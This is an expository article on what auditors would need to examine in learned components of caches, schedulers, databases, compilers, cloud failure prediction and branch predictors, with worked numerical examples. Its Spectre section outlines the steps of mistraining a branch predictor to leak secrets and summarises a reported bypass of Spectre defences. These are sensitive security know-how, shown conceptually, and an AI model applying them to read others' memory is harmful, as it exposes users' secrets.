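# Auditing Learned Components in Schedulers, Caches, Compilers and Other Computing Infrastructure

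## Learned components in operating systems, databases, networks, compilers and chip design

A learned component is a part of computing infrastructure whose decision rule comes from training on data or from automated search. Operating systems, databases, networks, compilers and chip-design tools make enormous numbers of small decisions, such as which program to run next, which data to keep in fast memory, how to order the steps of a database query, and where to put a block of circuitry on a chip. For decades, programmers handled most of these decisions with heuristics, which are fixed rules that give good but not provably best results. Some operators now use trained models, or code found by automated search, for a few of them.

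A policy is anything that maps the observed state of a system to a decision, such as a hand-written heuristic or a trained model. The workload is the stream of requests or jobs the system must serve, and a policy that suits one workload can do badly on another.

### Cache eviction as an example

A cache is a small, fast store that holds copies of data from a larger, slower one. If a requested item is in the cache (a hit), the system can return it quickly. If it isn't (a miss), the system has to fetch it from the slower store, and when the cache is full it must evict (remove) another item to make room. The best-known eviction heuristic, least recently used (LRU), evicts the item that has gone longest without a request.

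Take a cache with room for three items and the requests A, B, X, Y, A, B, Z, W, A, B. The first three requests miss and fill the cache. From the fourth on, LRU and a well-trained learned policy do different things:

| Request | LRU: result and new contents | Learned policy: result and new contents |
|---|---|---|
| Y | miss; B X Y | miss; A B Y |
| A | miss; X Y A | hit; A B Y |
| B | miss; Y A B | hit; A B Y |
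| Z | miss; A B Z | miss; A B Z |
| W | miss; B Z W | miss; A B W |
| A | miss; Z W A | hit; A B W |
| B | miss; W A B | hit; A B W |

LRU misses on all ten requests because it repeatedly evicts A and B shortly before they are requested again. The learned policy misses six times, which is the minimum for any policy because each of the six items has to be loaded once.

A, B and X had each had exactly one request, so the learned policy needs another feature to pick X as the item to drop. A feature is a measured quantity that a model takes as input. If the items are pieces of video and a viewer has just played X, Y, Z and W to the last byte, the policy can use that fact as a feature, because viewers seldom need a piece again once they have finished it. YouTube's caches use this feature, along with others such as the time since an item's last request and the gaps between its earlier ones (Song,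 Chen and colleagues, 2023, *HALP*). Training fits the model's internal numbers, called weights, to past examples, which here are records of which of two items was requested again first. Inference is the later use of the fitted model to score the items in the cache now.

YouTube's previous, hand-written rule also used the end-of-video-piece signal. It added a score based on that signal to a request-rate score and evicted the item with the lowest total. With the model, the weighting is learned instead of set by an engineer.

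This example favors the learned policy. If viewers start replaying a short clip and the requests become A, B, X, Y, X, Y, X, Y, LRU misses four times, while a model that keeps evicting finished pieces misses on all eight requests.

### What runs in production

The Android operating system sorts apps into five priority buckets to decide how often each may work in the background while the phone is on battery. According to Google's Android Developers site, the system may use a preloaded machine-learning app to predict how likely the user is to open each app. If the model predicts that an app won't be used for several hours, Android can put it in the "rare" bucket even if the user has just used it. Without the predictor, Android sorts apps by how recently the user opened them. Phone makers may also write their own algorithm. The buckets are in production, but whether a particular phone has a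 learned component depends on the manufacturer.

Data centre schedulers make similar decisions across thousands of servers. Google's Borg scheduler chooses a physical server for each new virtual machine, the software-defined computer that a cloud customer rents. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model inside Borg that predicts how much longer a virtual machine will run, so that Borg can group virtual machines likely to finish around the same time and free whole servers. Borg repeats the prediction as the virtual machine runs. In one example, the expected lifetime at the start is 0.2 days, but the average remaining time is four days for a virtual machine that has already run for a day and ten days for one that has run for a week. Google uses NILAS, the least invasive of the paper's algorithms, in production across its fleet for one family of virtual machines.

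Closer to the kernel, the core of the operating system, most examples are research prototypes. LinnOS predicts whether a read from a solid-state drive will be fast or slow. Saxena, Chen and colleagues use it as a test case in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (2025). *Mixture-of-Schedulers* (2025) proposes a model that recognises the type of workload and switches Linux to whichever processor scheduler suits it. In *SOL*, Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues built and tested three learning agents to manage cores, power and memory placement on cloud servers.

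A scheduler can be replaceable without being learned, though the two are easy to confuse. Linux 6.12 introduced sched_ext, a framework that lets operators load their own processor scheduler, and Meta (2026) uses it in production for its advertising service. Meta's engineers know what each thread of that service is for and wrote this knowledge into the scheduler by hand, and their account describes no training.

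In a database, the query optimiser decides how to execute a request, for example which tables to combine first. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (Tian, 2025) contrasts two ways to add learning to it. A "heart transplant" replaces the optimiser with a model, while a "pacemaker" keeps the optimiser and uses learning to adjust its settings. Tian's industrial examples are pacemakers, such as a Microsoft system that recommends hints to the optimiser of SCOPE, the company's internal query engine. Amazon has gone further with a related decision, which queries to run first and how many to run at once. Saxena et al. (2023), in *Auto-WLM*, report that the company's Auto-WLM system uses predictions of run time and memory to schedule every query on the Redshift data warehouse. Learned indexes, which predict where a record is stored, come mainly from research.

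One SQL Server feature is a borderline case of a learned component. It compares the number of rows the optimiser expected with the actual number, then chooses whether later runs of the same query should assume that conditions on different columns are independent, partly correlated or fully correlated. Tian discusses it under learned optimisation, but engineers wrote the three assumptions and the feature only uses data to choose among them. One workable test is whether an engineer can tell from the source code what a changed setting will do, which is possible for this feature but not for the weights of a neural network.

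Network software controls how fast data is sent, what route it takes, and which content is kept near users. HALP, the YouTube system, helps with the last of these tasks and has run in production since early 2022. Saxena and colleagues describe Orca, a research design for controlling sending speed in which a model makes slow adjustments on top of CUBIC, the hand-written rule that Linux uses by default.

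When a compiler translates source code into machine instructions, it decides, for example, whether to copy a small function into the places that call it (inlining). Google has added a trained inlining model to the LLVM compiler and reports using it on its own software. Chip-design tools decide where to place blocks of circuitry, and Google says several generations of its AI chips use layouts from its AlphaChip system.

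This is a short list, and production use may be rarer than the research literature suggests. *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (Xia, Nixon and colleagues, 2026) says that most, if not all, production systems use heuristics to decide what to evict. HALP is an exception, but its model chooses only among four candidates supplied by LRU.

### Why engineers want them

No hand-written rule is best for every workload. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues ran 17 eviction algorithms on 106 recorded request streams, each from a different customer, in *VULCAN* (2027). No algorithm performed best on even half of them. The ranking also changed with cache size. ARC, which shifts space between recently used and frequently used items, did better in tiny caches, while LIRS, another hand-written algorithm, did better in large ones. No one has enough engineers to choose or write the right rule for each customer by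 hand.

Meanwhile, the default rules are old. *LDOS*, a SIGOPS article from a research project that wants to build an operating system around learned policies, reports that Linux schedules processors with an algorithm first proposed in 1995 and adopted CUBIC, a network congestion control algorithm, about 20 years ago. Saxena and colleagues point to known weaknesses in current kernels, which can take up to half a second to allocate one large block of memory and can leave processor cores idle while tasks wait.

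Small percentage gains are worth money at this scale. HALP cut the bytes that YouTube's caches missed at peak hours by an average of 9.1%, while using 1.8% more processor time. At Google, 88% of virtual machines live less than an hour, but those that live longer consume 98% of the resources, so it is useful to predict which ones will last. Lifetime predictions raised the share of empty servers by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points, and Ling and colleagues estimate that a sustained increase of one point can be equivalent to 1% of a cluster's capacity. All these figures come from the companies that built the systems.

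### Why kernel developers resist them

Saxena and colleagues, drawing on their own experience and conversations with practitioners, describe four problems with using learned models in a kernel. Training minimises a single number, the loss, and it is hard to define a loss that penalises every bad system state, so a model can learn to make unsafe decisions. The model is also opaque. When it errs, engineers may be unable to recreate the inputs that led to the error, and a hostile program might manipulate its decisions. Running the model takes time and memory. Collecting its input features requires adding measurement code throughout a kernel that developers are reluctant to change.

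In February 2026, Dubeyko (2026) posted a request for comments on a machine-learning library for Linux. Dubeyko called machine learning in the kernel inevitable, but conceded that kernel code does not directly use floating-point arithmetic, which models need, and that training could slow the system badly. The proposal therefore puts the model in user space, where ordinary programs run, and the kernel requests recommendations from it. Corbet (2026) asked for documentation and, more important, for a real user of the library. Kara (2026) raised the risk of deadlock. To free memory, the kernel sometimes has to write data to disk first. If that write has to wait for a model's output, and the model needs memory to produce it, neither can proceed. Mason (2026) thought that BPF, an existing way to load small programs into the kernel, would provide 99% of what Dubeyko wanted. For a conference discussion,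 Mason would expect extensive data on some kernel component and a working prototype that improves on the kernel's current decisions.

The people who replied asked for evidence that a particular model does a particular job better, which seems fair to ask of any patch. None of them rejected learning in principle.

Database vendors hesitate for similar reasons. Tian lists the need to explain and debug decisions, the risk that a model trained on past queries will slow down new ones, and the resources that training and inference require.

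For caches, Xia and colleagues add that a model's predictions can become more accurate while its eviction decisions get worse. Suppose item A will next be requested 1,000 requests from now and item B 50 requests from now, so the cache should evict A. One model predicts 40 for A and 50 for B. Its squared error is (1000 − 40)² + (50 − 50)² = 921,600, and it wrongly evicts B. Another predicts 4,000 for A and 60 for B. Its squared error is (1000 − 4000)² + (50 − 60)² = 9,000,100, nearly ten times larger, but it correctly evicts A. Training on squared error would favour the first model, even though evicting B causes a miss sooner.

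Computational overhead has become less of an obstacle, at least outside the kernel. An earlier learned cache, LRB, scored 64 items per eviction, which would have increased YouTube's processor time by about 19%. HALP makes three comparisons among four items, at 720 nanoseconds each. Borg's model returns a result in a median of nine microseconds, which is negligible when placing a virtual machine but not for decisions a kernel makes every few microseconds. Opacity is still an obstacle. Christina Delimitrou, who applies machine learning to data centres at MIT, named it as a challenge in an October 2026 profile, *Using AI to mitigate the growing environmental threat of data centers* (Zewe, 2026).

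Here too, Saxena and colleagues admit, practitioners hold learned kernel rules to stricter standards than hand-written ones, even though the hand-written rules also break reasonable limits on delay.

### Three forms, and what an auditor needs to see

In an audit, someone other than a component's builder examines what the component does, on what evidence and with what limits. By that definition, the production papers on HALP, Auto-WLM and Borg's lifetime model are not audits, however careful their measurements. An auditor would have to examine different things depending on the component's form.

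Borg's lifetime model is consulted at run time but frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed between releases. Google ships it inside the Borg program and tests the two together. An auditor can therefore test the exact version in service on any input. But Google periodically retrains the model on recent data, so findings about one version may not hold for the next. The number of models also matters. Google trains one for its whole fleet, whereas a 2024 review of *Auto-WLM* reports that in Redshift, simple models trained locally outperformed global ones.

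HALP keeps learning while in service. It starts from random weights, records which item in each compared pair is requested first, and updates itself after every 1,024 such examples. YouTube's engineers therefore don't have to run a separate training process or manage model versions. Because the model keeps changing, an audit has to cover the learning procedure and the traffic that feeds it, and it needs dated snapshots of the weights. Song and colleagues concede that HALP could in theory perform worse if shifts in the workload coincided with its retraining period, though they have not observed this in production.

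In the research system Vulcan, a language model writes candidate heuristics and a scoring program tries each on recorded workloads. The search returns the best one, which runs without the model. Google's AlphaEvolve works in broadly the same way, and AlphaChip's model likewise finishes the chip layout before the chip is made. An auditor can inspect the finished product in these cases, but also needs the scoring program and its test workloads, because they determined what counted as good. Passing tests is weak evidence by itself. When Dwivedula and colleagues let a coding agent write ten eviction heuristics without Vulcan's restrictions, one contained a memory bug that testing had not triggered.

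Whatever the form, an auditor would also need:

- confirmation that the installation under review contains a learned component at all, which on Android can differ from phone to phone;
- the range of decisions open to it (in Borg, efficient packing comes near the end of an ordered list of criteria and only breaks ties that earlier ones leave);
- the features, how the system measures them, and the source and dates of the training data;
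- the quantity that training optimised, next to the one the operators care about;
- a log of inputs and decisions from the time they happened, since nobody may be able to recreate them later;
- the policy that takes over when the operator switches the component off;
- results for the worst-served machines and workloads as well as the average.

A learned cache that performs well on average can still do worse than a simple rule on some traces. Xia and colleagues compared learned caches with first in, first out (FIFO), which evicts whatever arrived earliest. On its worst trace, 3L-Cache, the best earlier algorithm on average, had a miss ratio 8.8% higher than FIFO's. Xia and colleagues' own design, in which a frozen model only sets the parameters of a hand-written rule, had a miss ratio at most 0.8% higher than FIFO's.

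Getting such results from a live service is harder. Miss ratios on six identically configured YouTube machines in one rack differed so much that a plain comparison could not isolate the effect of a new policy. Song and colleagues therefore treat each measured improvement as the sum of a true impact and noise, and estimate how the true impact varies across the fleet. Outsiders would need YouTube's data to repeat the analysis. Google offers two traces to parties who sign a data-sharing agreement.

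## What a wrong prediction can and cannot break

Error rates and miss ratios measure how often a learned component does badly, but how much harm follows depends on the system around it. A component's decision authority is the effect its worst possible output would have on the system, regardless of how accurate the component is. To work it out, an auditor can imagine that a saboteur has replaced the model and always picks the most harmful output the interface allows. The saboteur may also answer late or never, which is how the kernel deadlock that Kara warned about would arise.

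The harm can take four forms. The system can return a wrong result, such as a query answer with records missing, or return the right result slowly. It can also stop serving people, or leak information even when every answer is right and on time.

A learned cache's predictions have little effect on whether results are correct. However badly YouTube's model chooses what to evict, the viewer still gets the right video, because a miss sends the request to the slower store. But if every request missed, the slower store might be overloaded, causing an outage.

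### The learned index

A database index gives the location of a record. The usual kind, the B-tree, is a tree of keys that the database follows down to the right block of records. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) proposed instead using a model that predicts a record's position in the sorted list of records from its key.

In the simplest example, a million keys run upwards from 1,000,000 without gaps, so key 1,000,009 is at position 10. Subtracting 999,999 from any key gives its exact position. Real keys have gaps and clusters, so a model's prediction will usually be somewhat off. For example, it might predict position 500,000 for a key that is at 500,070.

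The database corrects the error with a bound that it computes when it builds the index. It runs the model on every stored key and records the largest error in each direction. If neither exceeds 100, a key predicted to be at position 500,000 must lie between positions 499,900 and 500,100. Binary search then finds it by repeatedly comparing the wanted key with the middle one and discarding half the range.

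| Largest error of the model | Positions to search | Comparisons, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 200,001 | 18 |
| no model, full binary search | 1,000,000 | 20 |

A good model therefore saves 12 of the 20 comparisons. If the model is useless, the database still finds the record, but it saves no comparisons and wastes the time it took to run the model.

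That wasted time can be large. Kraska and colleagues' first attempt, a small neural network running in general-purpose machine-learning software, took about 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction, while a B-tree took about 300 to go from root to leaf. Their redesigned index, which uses two layers of very simple models, found a key among about 200 million map locations in 82 to 98 nanoseconds, compared with 265 for the fastest B-tree.

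A single badly predicted key can also slow down lookups for all the others. *Lower Bounds for the Algorithmic Complexity of Learned Indexes* (2026) points out that a fixed window has to cover the largest error over all keys, even when the error for the key being looked up is small. If one key in the million is off by 100,000, the limit rises from 8 comparisons to 18 for every lookup, and an attacker who can insert keys might try to cause this. Exponential search avoids the problem by starting at the predicted position and doubling its step until it has passed the key, so the number of comparisons depends on that key's own error. Kraska and colleagues instead record separate errors for each small model in the bottom layer, and can substitute a B-tree for any model whose error exceeds a threshold. In the worst case, the whole index becomes B-trees again.

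### Keys the model has not seen

The definition of a learned index in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020) requires that it never produce an incorrect search window. The recorded error guarantees this only for the keys the database measured. The lack of a guarantee for other keys doesn't affect exact lookups of absent keys, since any window gives the correct answer, "not found", but it can affect range queries.

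Suppose key 7,000 is at position 500, key 7,010 is at position 501, and the recorded error is 100. A user asks for every record from 7,005 upwards, so the answer should start at position 501. Key 7,005 isn't stored, so the recorded error doesn't cover it, and the model predicts position 900. The database searches positions 800 to 1,000, finds that every key there is larger than 7,005, and returns position 800 as the start. The result omits 299 records, and the user sees no error message.

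One fix is to require a monotonic model, whose prediction never falls as the key rises. The prediction for 7,005 must then lie between those for 7,000 and 7,010, that is, between 400 and 601. The true start is at most 101 positions away, and one extra position in the window covers it. The other fix is to check whether the search ended at the edge of its window, as it did here at 800, and if so to widen the window and search again.

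New records cause a more serious error. If the database inserts 500 records near the front of the list, every later record moves by 500 positions. That is far more than the recorded error of 100, so exact lookups start to miss records that exist. B-trees also need rebalancing after insertions, as Kraska and colleagues note, but database engineers have had decades to get that right.

The same paper also describes a model whose mistakes would directly produce wrong results. A Bloom filter is a compact structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set, sometimes giving a false yes but never a false no. The researchers trained a neural network to do this job for 1.7 million phishing addresses. With the threshold set to allow 0.5% false alarms, the network missed 55% of the addresses, or about 935,000. The researchers put these in an ordinary Bloom filter and checked it whenever the network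 returned no. Together, the network and filter miss none of the listed addresses and take up 1.31 megabytes, compared with 2.04 for a conventional filter with a 1% false-alarm rate.

Each protection works only for the version of the model it was built for. If an engineer retrains the network but keeps the old backup filter, or retrains the index but keeps the old error bound, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the new model is more accurate.

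### Menus with only safe choices

Another way to limit a component's authority is to let it choose only among options that all give the right answer. For example, a database can combine two tables by several methods that return the same rows. A loop join checks each row of one table against the other, while a hash join first builds a lookup table.

*Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020) adds a learned component that gives hints to an existing query optimiser. Each hint is a switch that forbids one method, such as loop joins. According to *A Query Optimization Method Utilizing Large Language Models* (2025), Bao chooses among 48 combinations of six on/off switches. For each query, the optimiser draws up a plan under every combination, and a neural network predicts how long each plan will take. Bao runs the plan with the shortest predicted time and adds the measured time to its training data.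 When Bao retrains, it leaves some randomness in the network's weights so that it sometimes tries plans for which it has little data.

Marcus and colleagues assume that every valid set of hints leads to a plan with the correct result, so a wrong choice among valid sets can't make the result incorrect. Engineers also have to know in advance which sets are valid. In PostgreSQL, for instance, a set that disables loop, hash and merge joins all at once is invalid.

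Bao can still make a query very slow. Forbidding loop joins made one benchmark query three times faster in PostgreSQL and another almost 50 times slower. A one-second query slowed that much would exceed a 30-second timeout, and the application would get no answer. Marcus and colleagues report 100-fold slowdowns from earlier learned optimisers, which replaced all or much of the traditional optimiser. Microsoft's production descendant of Bao has fewer options to choose from and, according to *HERO* (2024), explores changes to only a single hint.

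A short menu also makes mistakes easier to trace. An engineer can look up which hints Bao chose for a slow query and write a rule against them. *A Query Optimization Method Utilizing Large Language Models* found that pg_hint_plan, a PostgreSQL add-on for more detailed hints, doesn't always follow the hints it receives, so the log should also include the plan that ran.

Google's inlining model for the LLVM compiler has the same kind of protection, because a program computes the same result whether or not the compiler inlines a function. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced the rule that decides whether to inline and kept the code that does the inlining. The model takes 11 features, such as the number of places that call the function, and returns yes or no.

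The compiler never uses the model for decisions that affect correctness. If a programmer has marked a function "no inline", for example, the compiler does not inline it. LLVM's *Machine Learning* guide makes this separation the starting point for any learned optimisation. Besides inlining, the guide lists one decision that has a model so far, register allocation, which determines what values stay in the processor's fastest storage.

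In tests, the trained models made programs up to 7% smaller than LLVM's size-saving setting did. The worst a model could do is inline everything, which would bloat the program and make later compilation stages very slow. Trofin and colleagues therefore set a hard limit on how much the code in one compilation unit may grow.

Bao and MLGO both rely on older software for their safety. An unusual but permitted choice by the model can make the optimiser or compiler run code that engineers have rarely tested, and a bug that predates the model may then produce a wrong result. Users would encounter that bug only after the model was introduced.

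### Choices that can take a service down

Some learned components choose among actions that are not all safe. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, uses one called Narya to predict which physical servers will fail and to act before they do. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, by Levy, Yao and colleagues, describes its first 15 months in production. Narya predicts failures using 51 hand-written rules and a trained model. A second learned part chooses how to respond to a suspect server. It can do nothing, keep new virtual machines off the server, move running ones elsewhere with hardly a pause, restart the server's operating system, or disconnect the virtual machines and recreate them on a healthy server.

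Any of these choices can be wrong. In one case the system predicted a 70% chance that a server would fail, and nobody acted. The server failed 31 hours later and took 17 virtual machines offline, one of which had been placed there after the warning. Azure needed about 74 minutes to recreate them elsewhere. Acting on a false alarm can also needlessly disconnect customers on a healthy server.

Narya's precision was 79.49%, so about one warning in five was a false alarm, and its recall was 50.7%, so it missed about half the failures. It still reduced interruptions by 26% compared with the fixed plan Azure had used before. Always taking the best available action would have reduced them by 35%. These are Microsoft's own estimates, but they suggest that a component with this much authority can be worth having without being right nearly all the time.

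Narya learns which actions work by trying them on servers that customers are using, so some customers get the worse action by design. In one trial, engineers tested whether restarting the operating system would help servers with disk-controller errors. Narya tried it on 51 servers, and it worked on none.

A saboteur who controlled Narya's output could flag every server in a region. Azure would then run out of room for new virtual machines, and moving the existing ones could overload any servers that were left. Levy and colleagues limit how many servers in a cluster one rule can close to new machines at a time, partly to prevent such cascades. Outdated prediction rules did wrongly flag many servers within a short period. The team also found that Narya's measure of harm sometimes missed problems that affected customers, so they began to monitor support tickets as well.

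Unlike Narya, a processor scheduler only decides when each program runs, but it can still stop a service by delaying it enough. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. If a bad scheduling policy wastes a fifth of the processor's time, capacity falls to 800 and the queue grows by 100 requests every second. After 40 seconds the queue holds 4,000 requests, and a new one has to wait five seconds. If users' programs give up after five seconds and the service answers in order of arrival, it soon works only on requests that have already been abandoned, so a 20% loss of speed has caused a complete outage. Automatic retries make the queue even longer.

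A scheduler could also make a healthy server appear to have failed. Azure's controller marks a server as unhealthy when its monitoring program stops answering. A scheduling policy that never gave that program processor time would presumably have the same effect as a crash. To know what a scheduler can break, an auditor therefore needs a list of every deadline that other parts of the system enforce.

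### Branch predictors and Spectre

Processors contain learned components too. A branch is a point where a program goes one of two ways depending on a condition. If the condition depends on a value in main memory, the processor may have to wait several hundred cycles for that value. Instead, it predicts which way the branch will go and starts executing the instructions on that path, which engineers call speculative execution.

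In *Neural Methods for Dynamic Branch Prediction*, Jiménez and Lin proposed predicting branches with a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. AMD, Oracle and Samsung have since used perceptron-based predictors in their products. The predictor represents each recent branch as +1 if the program took it and −1 if not, multiplies each value by a weight, and adds the results to a constant called the bias. If the total is zero or more, it predicts "taken". With a bias of 1, weights of 2 and −3, and a history of +1 and −1, the total is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the prediction is "taken". If the program does not take the branch, training changes the bias to 0 and the weights to 1 and −2, and the same history gives a total of 3. Two more such errors would reverse the prediction.

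A wrong branch prediction causes only a very short delay. AMD (2017) gives the penalty for one processor family as 12 to 18 cycles, most often 16, or four billionths of a second at four gigahertz. The processor checks every prediction. When one is wrong, it restores its earlier state and takes the other path, so the program's result never changes. A branch predictor has about as little authority over results, speed and availability as a component can have.

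People had assumed for this reason that wrong predictions had no security implications. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed otherwise. Their attack can target a piece of code that checks whether a requested position lies inside a list before reading it:

1. The attacker makes many valid requests, which trains the predictor to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker then requests a position outside the list, where a secret byte is stored. The list's length is not in the processor's cache, so the check takes a while.
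3. The processor predicts that the check will pass and reads the secret, say the number 83. The next instruction uses that number to choose a location in a second list, 83 × 256 = 21,248, and loads it into the cache.
4. The check fails. The processor discards the work, but the loaded data stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 possible locations. The fast one reveals that the secret was 83.

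Kocher and colleagues repeated this to read the entire memory of a test program. They also read a browser's memory using JavaScript, which ordinary web pages can run. The attack works on predictors much simpler than a perceptron, because it needs only a predictor that adapts to past branches and a processor that leaves traces of its mistakes.

Defences do not fully stop attackers from mistraining the predictor. One defence cleans the predictor's state before the kernel uses it. In August 2026 MIT News reported that a key assumption behind many such defences does not hold. Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan had timed a hardware interrupt to arrive between the cleaning and the use, which let them mistrain the predictor again. On an AMD machine with the default defences switched on, their program read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy, according to The Hacker News' *New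 Interrupt Injection Attack Can Bypass Spectre v2 Defenses* (2026). A kilobyte takes about three minutes at that rate, but the program still found and read the system's password hashes in five of ten tries.

Decision authority therefore has to include everything that other people can observe, especially how long things take. This also applies to MLGO, because a compiler's guarantee to preserve a program's meaning covers its results but not its timing. Programmers write some encryption code so that its running time doesn't depend on the secret key, and an auditor would have to test the timing of such code separately.

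### One model in three places

A hypothetical fleet has 10,000 servers with 16 virtual machines each, and 100 of the servers will fail this week. A model with Narya's precision and recall would flag 64 servers, 51 correctly and 13 wrongly. Engineers could use these flags in at least three ways.

| What a flag does | Cost of the 13 false alarms | Worst possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the server up the list for this week's inspection of the whole fleet | Technicians look at 13 healthy servers early | The 100 failing servers come last, and many fail before anyone looks |
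| Blocks new virtual machines on the server | 13 healthy servers have some idle space | No customer can start a virtual machine anywhere |
| Restarts the server immediately | 208 virtual machines go down for nothing | All 160,000 virtual machines go down together |

The model, its training data and its error rate are the same in every row. Limiting restarts to 20 a day would reduce the worst case in the last row to 320 virtual machines a day without changing the model.

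Replacing the model with a hand-written rule, such as "flag any server with more than two disk errors", would not change the last column either. Authority alone is therefore no reason to examine learned components more strictly than hand-written ones. The reason must be how likely the bad outputs are and how well engineers can foresee them. An engineer might also change the flags' authority without changing the model, by editing one line of configuration to move them from the first row to the third. An audit of the model alone would miss this change.

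## Unfamiliar and hostile workloads

A component's authority limits how much harm it can do, but how often it does harm depends largely on whether its inputs resemble its training data. A change between the two is called a distribution shift. For databases, *NeurBench* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data drift, in which the stored records change, from workload drift, in which users change their queries or how often they send them.

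Zhao and colleagues also measure the size of a shift with a drift factor, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If an outcome has probability p before the shift and q after it, and m is the average of p and q, the drift factor is the average of two sums over all outcomes, one of p·log₂(p/m) and the other of q·log₂(q/m). For example, suppose 90% of queries were short and 10% long during training, and the split is now even. The values of m are 0.7 and 0.3, the sums are 0.168 and 0.126, and the drift factor is about 0.15.

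The reverse change, from half and half to 90% and 10%, gives the same 0.15 but is probably less dangerous, because the model was trained on plenty of both kinds. An engineer still has to measure separately how much a shift hurts performance.

### Averages and tails

A tail regression is a change that makes the rare worst cases worse, whatever it does to the average. Suppose each of 1,000 requests takes 10 milliseconds under an old policy. Under a new one, 990 of them take 6 milliseconds and the other 10 take 200. The new average is (990 × 6 + 10 × 200) / 1,000 = 7.94 milliseconds, a 21% improvement, but one request in a hundred now takes 20 times as long. If a web page makes 100 such requests in parallel and their delays are independent, about 63% of page loads (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) will include at least one slow request and take longer than before.

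A small shift in the workload can then make the average worse too. If a share p of requests is slow, the average is 6 + 194p milliseconds, which exceeds the old average of 10 once p passes 2.1%, about twice its original value.

### Row counts after the data changes

A query optimiser picks a plan partly by estimating how many rows each step will return (cardinality estimation). The usual measure of accuracy is the q-error, the factor by which an estimate is too high or too low. An estimate of 50 for a step that returns 1,000 rows has a q-error of 20, and a perfect estimate has a q-error of 1.

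Hand-written estimators keep simple statistics about each column and often assume that columns are independent. If 2% of a million customers live in France and 1% live in Paris, independence implies that 200 customers satisfy both conditions. The true number is 10,000, so the q-error is 50.

Learned estimators can pick up such correlations. *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (2020) compared five of them with three database systems. On one data set, the worst q-error over 10,000 queries was about 200,000 for PostgreSQL and 161 for Naru, a neural network. The researchers then added 20% new rows, in which high values in one column went with high values in every other, and let queries keep arriving while the models updated. If an update takes 75 minutes of a 100-minute period, the outdated model answers three quarters of the queries. Several models updated too slowly. DeepDB updated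 quickly but missed the new correlations, and in one test its 99th-percentile error was about 100 times that of a commercial database.

That shift was deliberately severe. A year later, *Cardinality Estimation in DBMS* (2021) trained models on the half of a data set from before 2014, then inserted the rest. It judged estimators that learn from past queries impractical for changing databases, but considered those that model the data directly more promising. The end-to-end performance of one of these, BayesCard, did not drop after the insertion.

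Newer work has weakened the objection that learned estimators can't keep up. LiteCard, the system in *Is it Bigger than a Breadbox* (2025), learns in small steps as queries run. It starts with PostgreSQL's estimates and replaces them as its history grows. Over 5,000 queries, its training took 37 seconds, compared with 1,466 to 14,828 seconds for estimators trained in batches. Some databases also change more slowly than the early tests assumed. According to *Data-Agnostic Cardinality Learning from Imperfect Workloads* (2025), user data in ByteDance's production systems typically stays the same throughout a week, so the estimator's developers retrain it weekly.

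The largest errors have been harder to reduce. In *Can Large Language Models be a Cardinality Estimator?* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama model had the lowest median and 90th-percentile errors on skewed data it had not seen before, but the improvement was smaller at higher percentiles. The prompt includes estimates from PostgreSQL and another model, and the paper suggests that the Llama model may inherit their mistakes on extreme cases.

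All of these figures are about accuracy, and what users notice is running time. Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026), in *SWatcher+*, measured both. They filled a PostgreSQL database with 60 days of sales records, then moved the window forward by 60 days until none of the original records in the changing tables remained. Along the way they ran 3,000 queries of one type at a time, with several ways of looking after a learned estimator. For one type the results, in seconds, were:

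| Approach | Running the queries | Overhead, including retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 1,088 | 5 | 1,093 |
| Retrain after every 10 days of updates | 1,014 | 178 | 1,192 |
| Retrain after every 30 days of updates | 1,035 | 44 | 1,079 |
| Correct selected estimates (SWatcher+) | 986 | 31 | 1,017 |

Frequent retraining made the queries faster but increased the total time. SWatcher+, the researchers' own system, corrects an estimate only when it expects the change to produce a noticeably better plan. It changed the estimates for 13% of the queries. A rival method that corrects every error above 5% was far more accurate, with a 90th-percentile q-error of 1.20 against about 2.2 for SWatcher+, but took 1,206 seconds.

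The outdated model mainly slowed a few queries. With the true row counts for conditions on single tables, the workload would have run in 985 seconds, so the outdated estimates added about 103 seconds. The 10% of queries that would have sped up the most with the true counts accounted for 79 of those seconds, and the outdated model roughly doubled their running time. Most of the other queries' running times barely changed.

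Better estimates can slow queries down. For three other query types, 16% to 33% of queries ran at least 50 milliseconds slower when Liu and colleagues supplied the true counts. PostgreSQL combined these counts with its own wrong assumptions about joins, and errors in the original estimates had apparently partly offset those assumptions. An auditor who looked only at q-errors would recommend a change that slows these queries.

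### Feedback loops

A feedback loop arises when a policy's decisions change the data it later learns from. Query optimisers have this loop built in, because a database observes true row counts only for the steps of the plan it ran. Suppose an estimator predicts a million rows for a step that would return 100. The optimiser avoids any plan that begins with that step, so the database never counts the rows and the estimate is never corrected. An underestimate would make the optimiser more likely to choose the step, and running it would reveal the error. The errors that survive over time should therefore tend to be overestimates.

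SWatcher+ can escape this loop by running extra queries to count rows, which takes time. ByteDance's systems have less information, because they record only the final row count of each query and nothing about the intermediate steps.

The loop is tighter in reinforcement learning, where a policy tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) studied a simulated service that sends a second copy of a request when the first is slow to return. The policy chooses how long to wait before sending it. Copies help when one server has stalled, but on a busy system the extra work lengthens the queues, so more requests pass the waiting limit and the service sends still more copies. When a policy trained on the live workload without safeguards, the delay of the slowest requests could grow without bound.

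A common family of these methods trains only on data that the current policy has just produced, then discards it. As a result, the policy in the study forgot how to handle earlier workloads. When one returned, the policy had to relearn it, and users got worse performance in the meantime. To fix this, the researchers trained a separate policy for each workload and added a detector to identify the active workload, along with a simple default policy that takes over when delays pass a threshold. General-purpose change detectors did badly on realistic traffic, while detectors using features that an engineer had chosen for the system did better.

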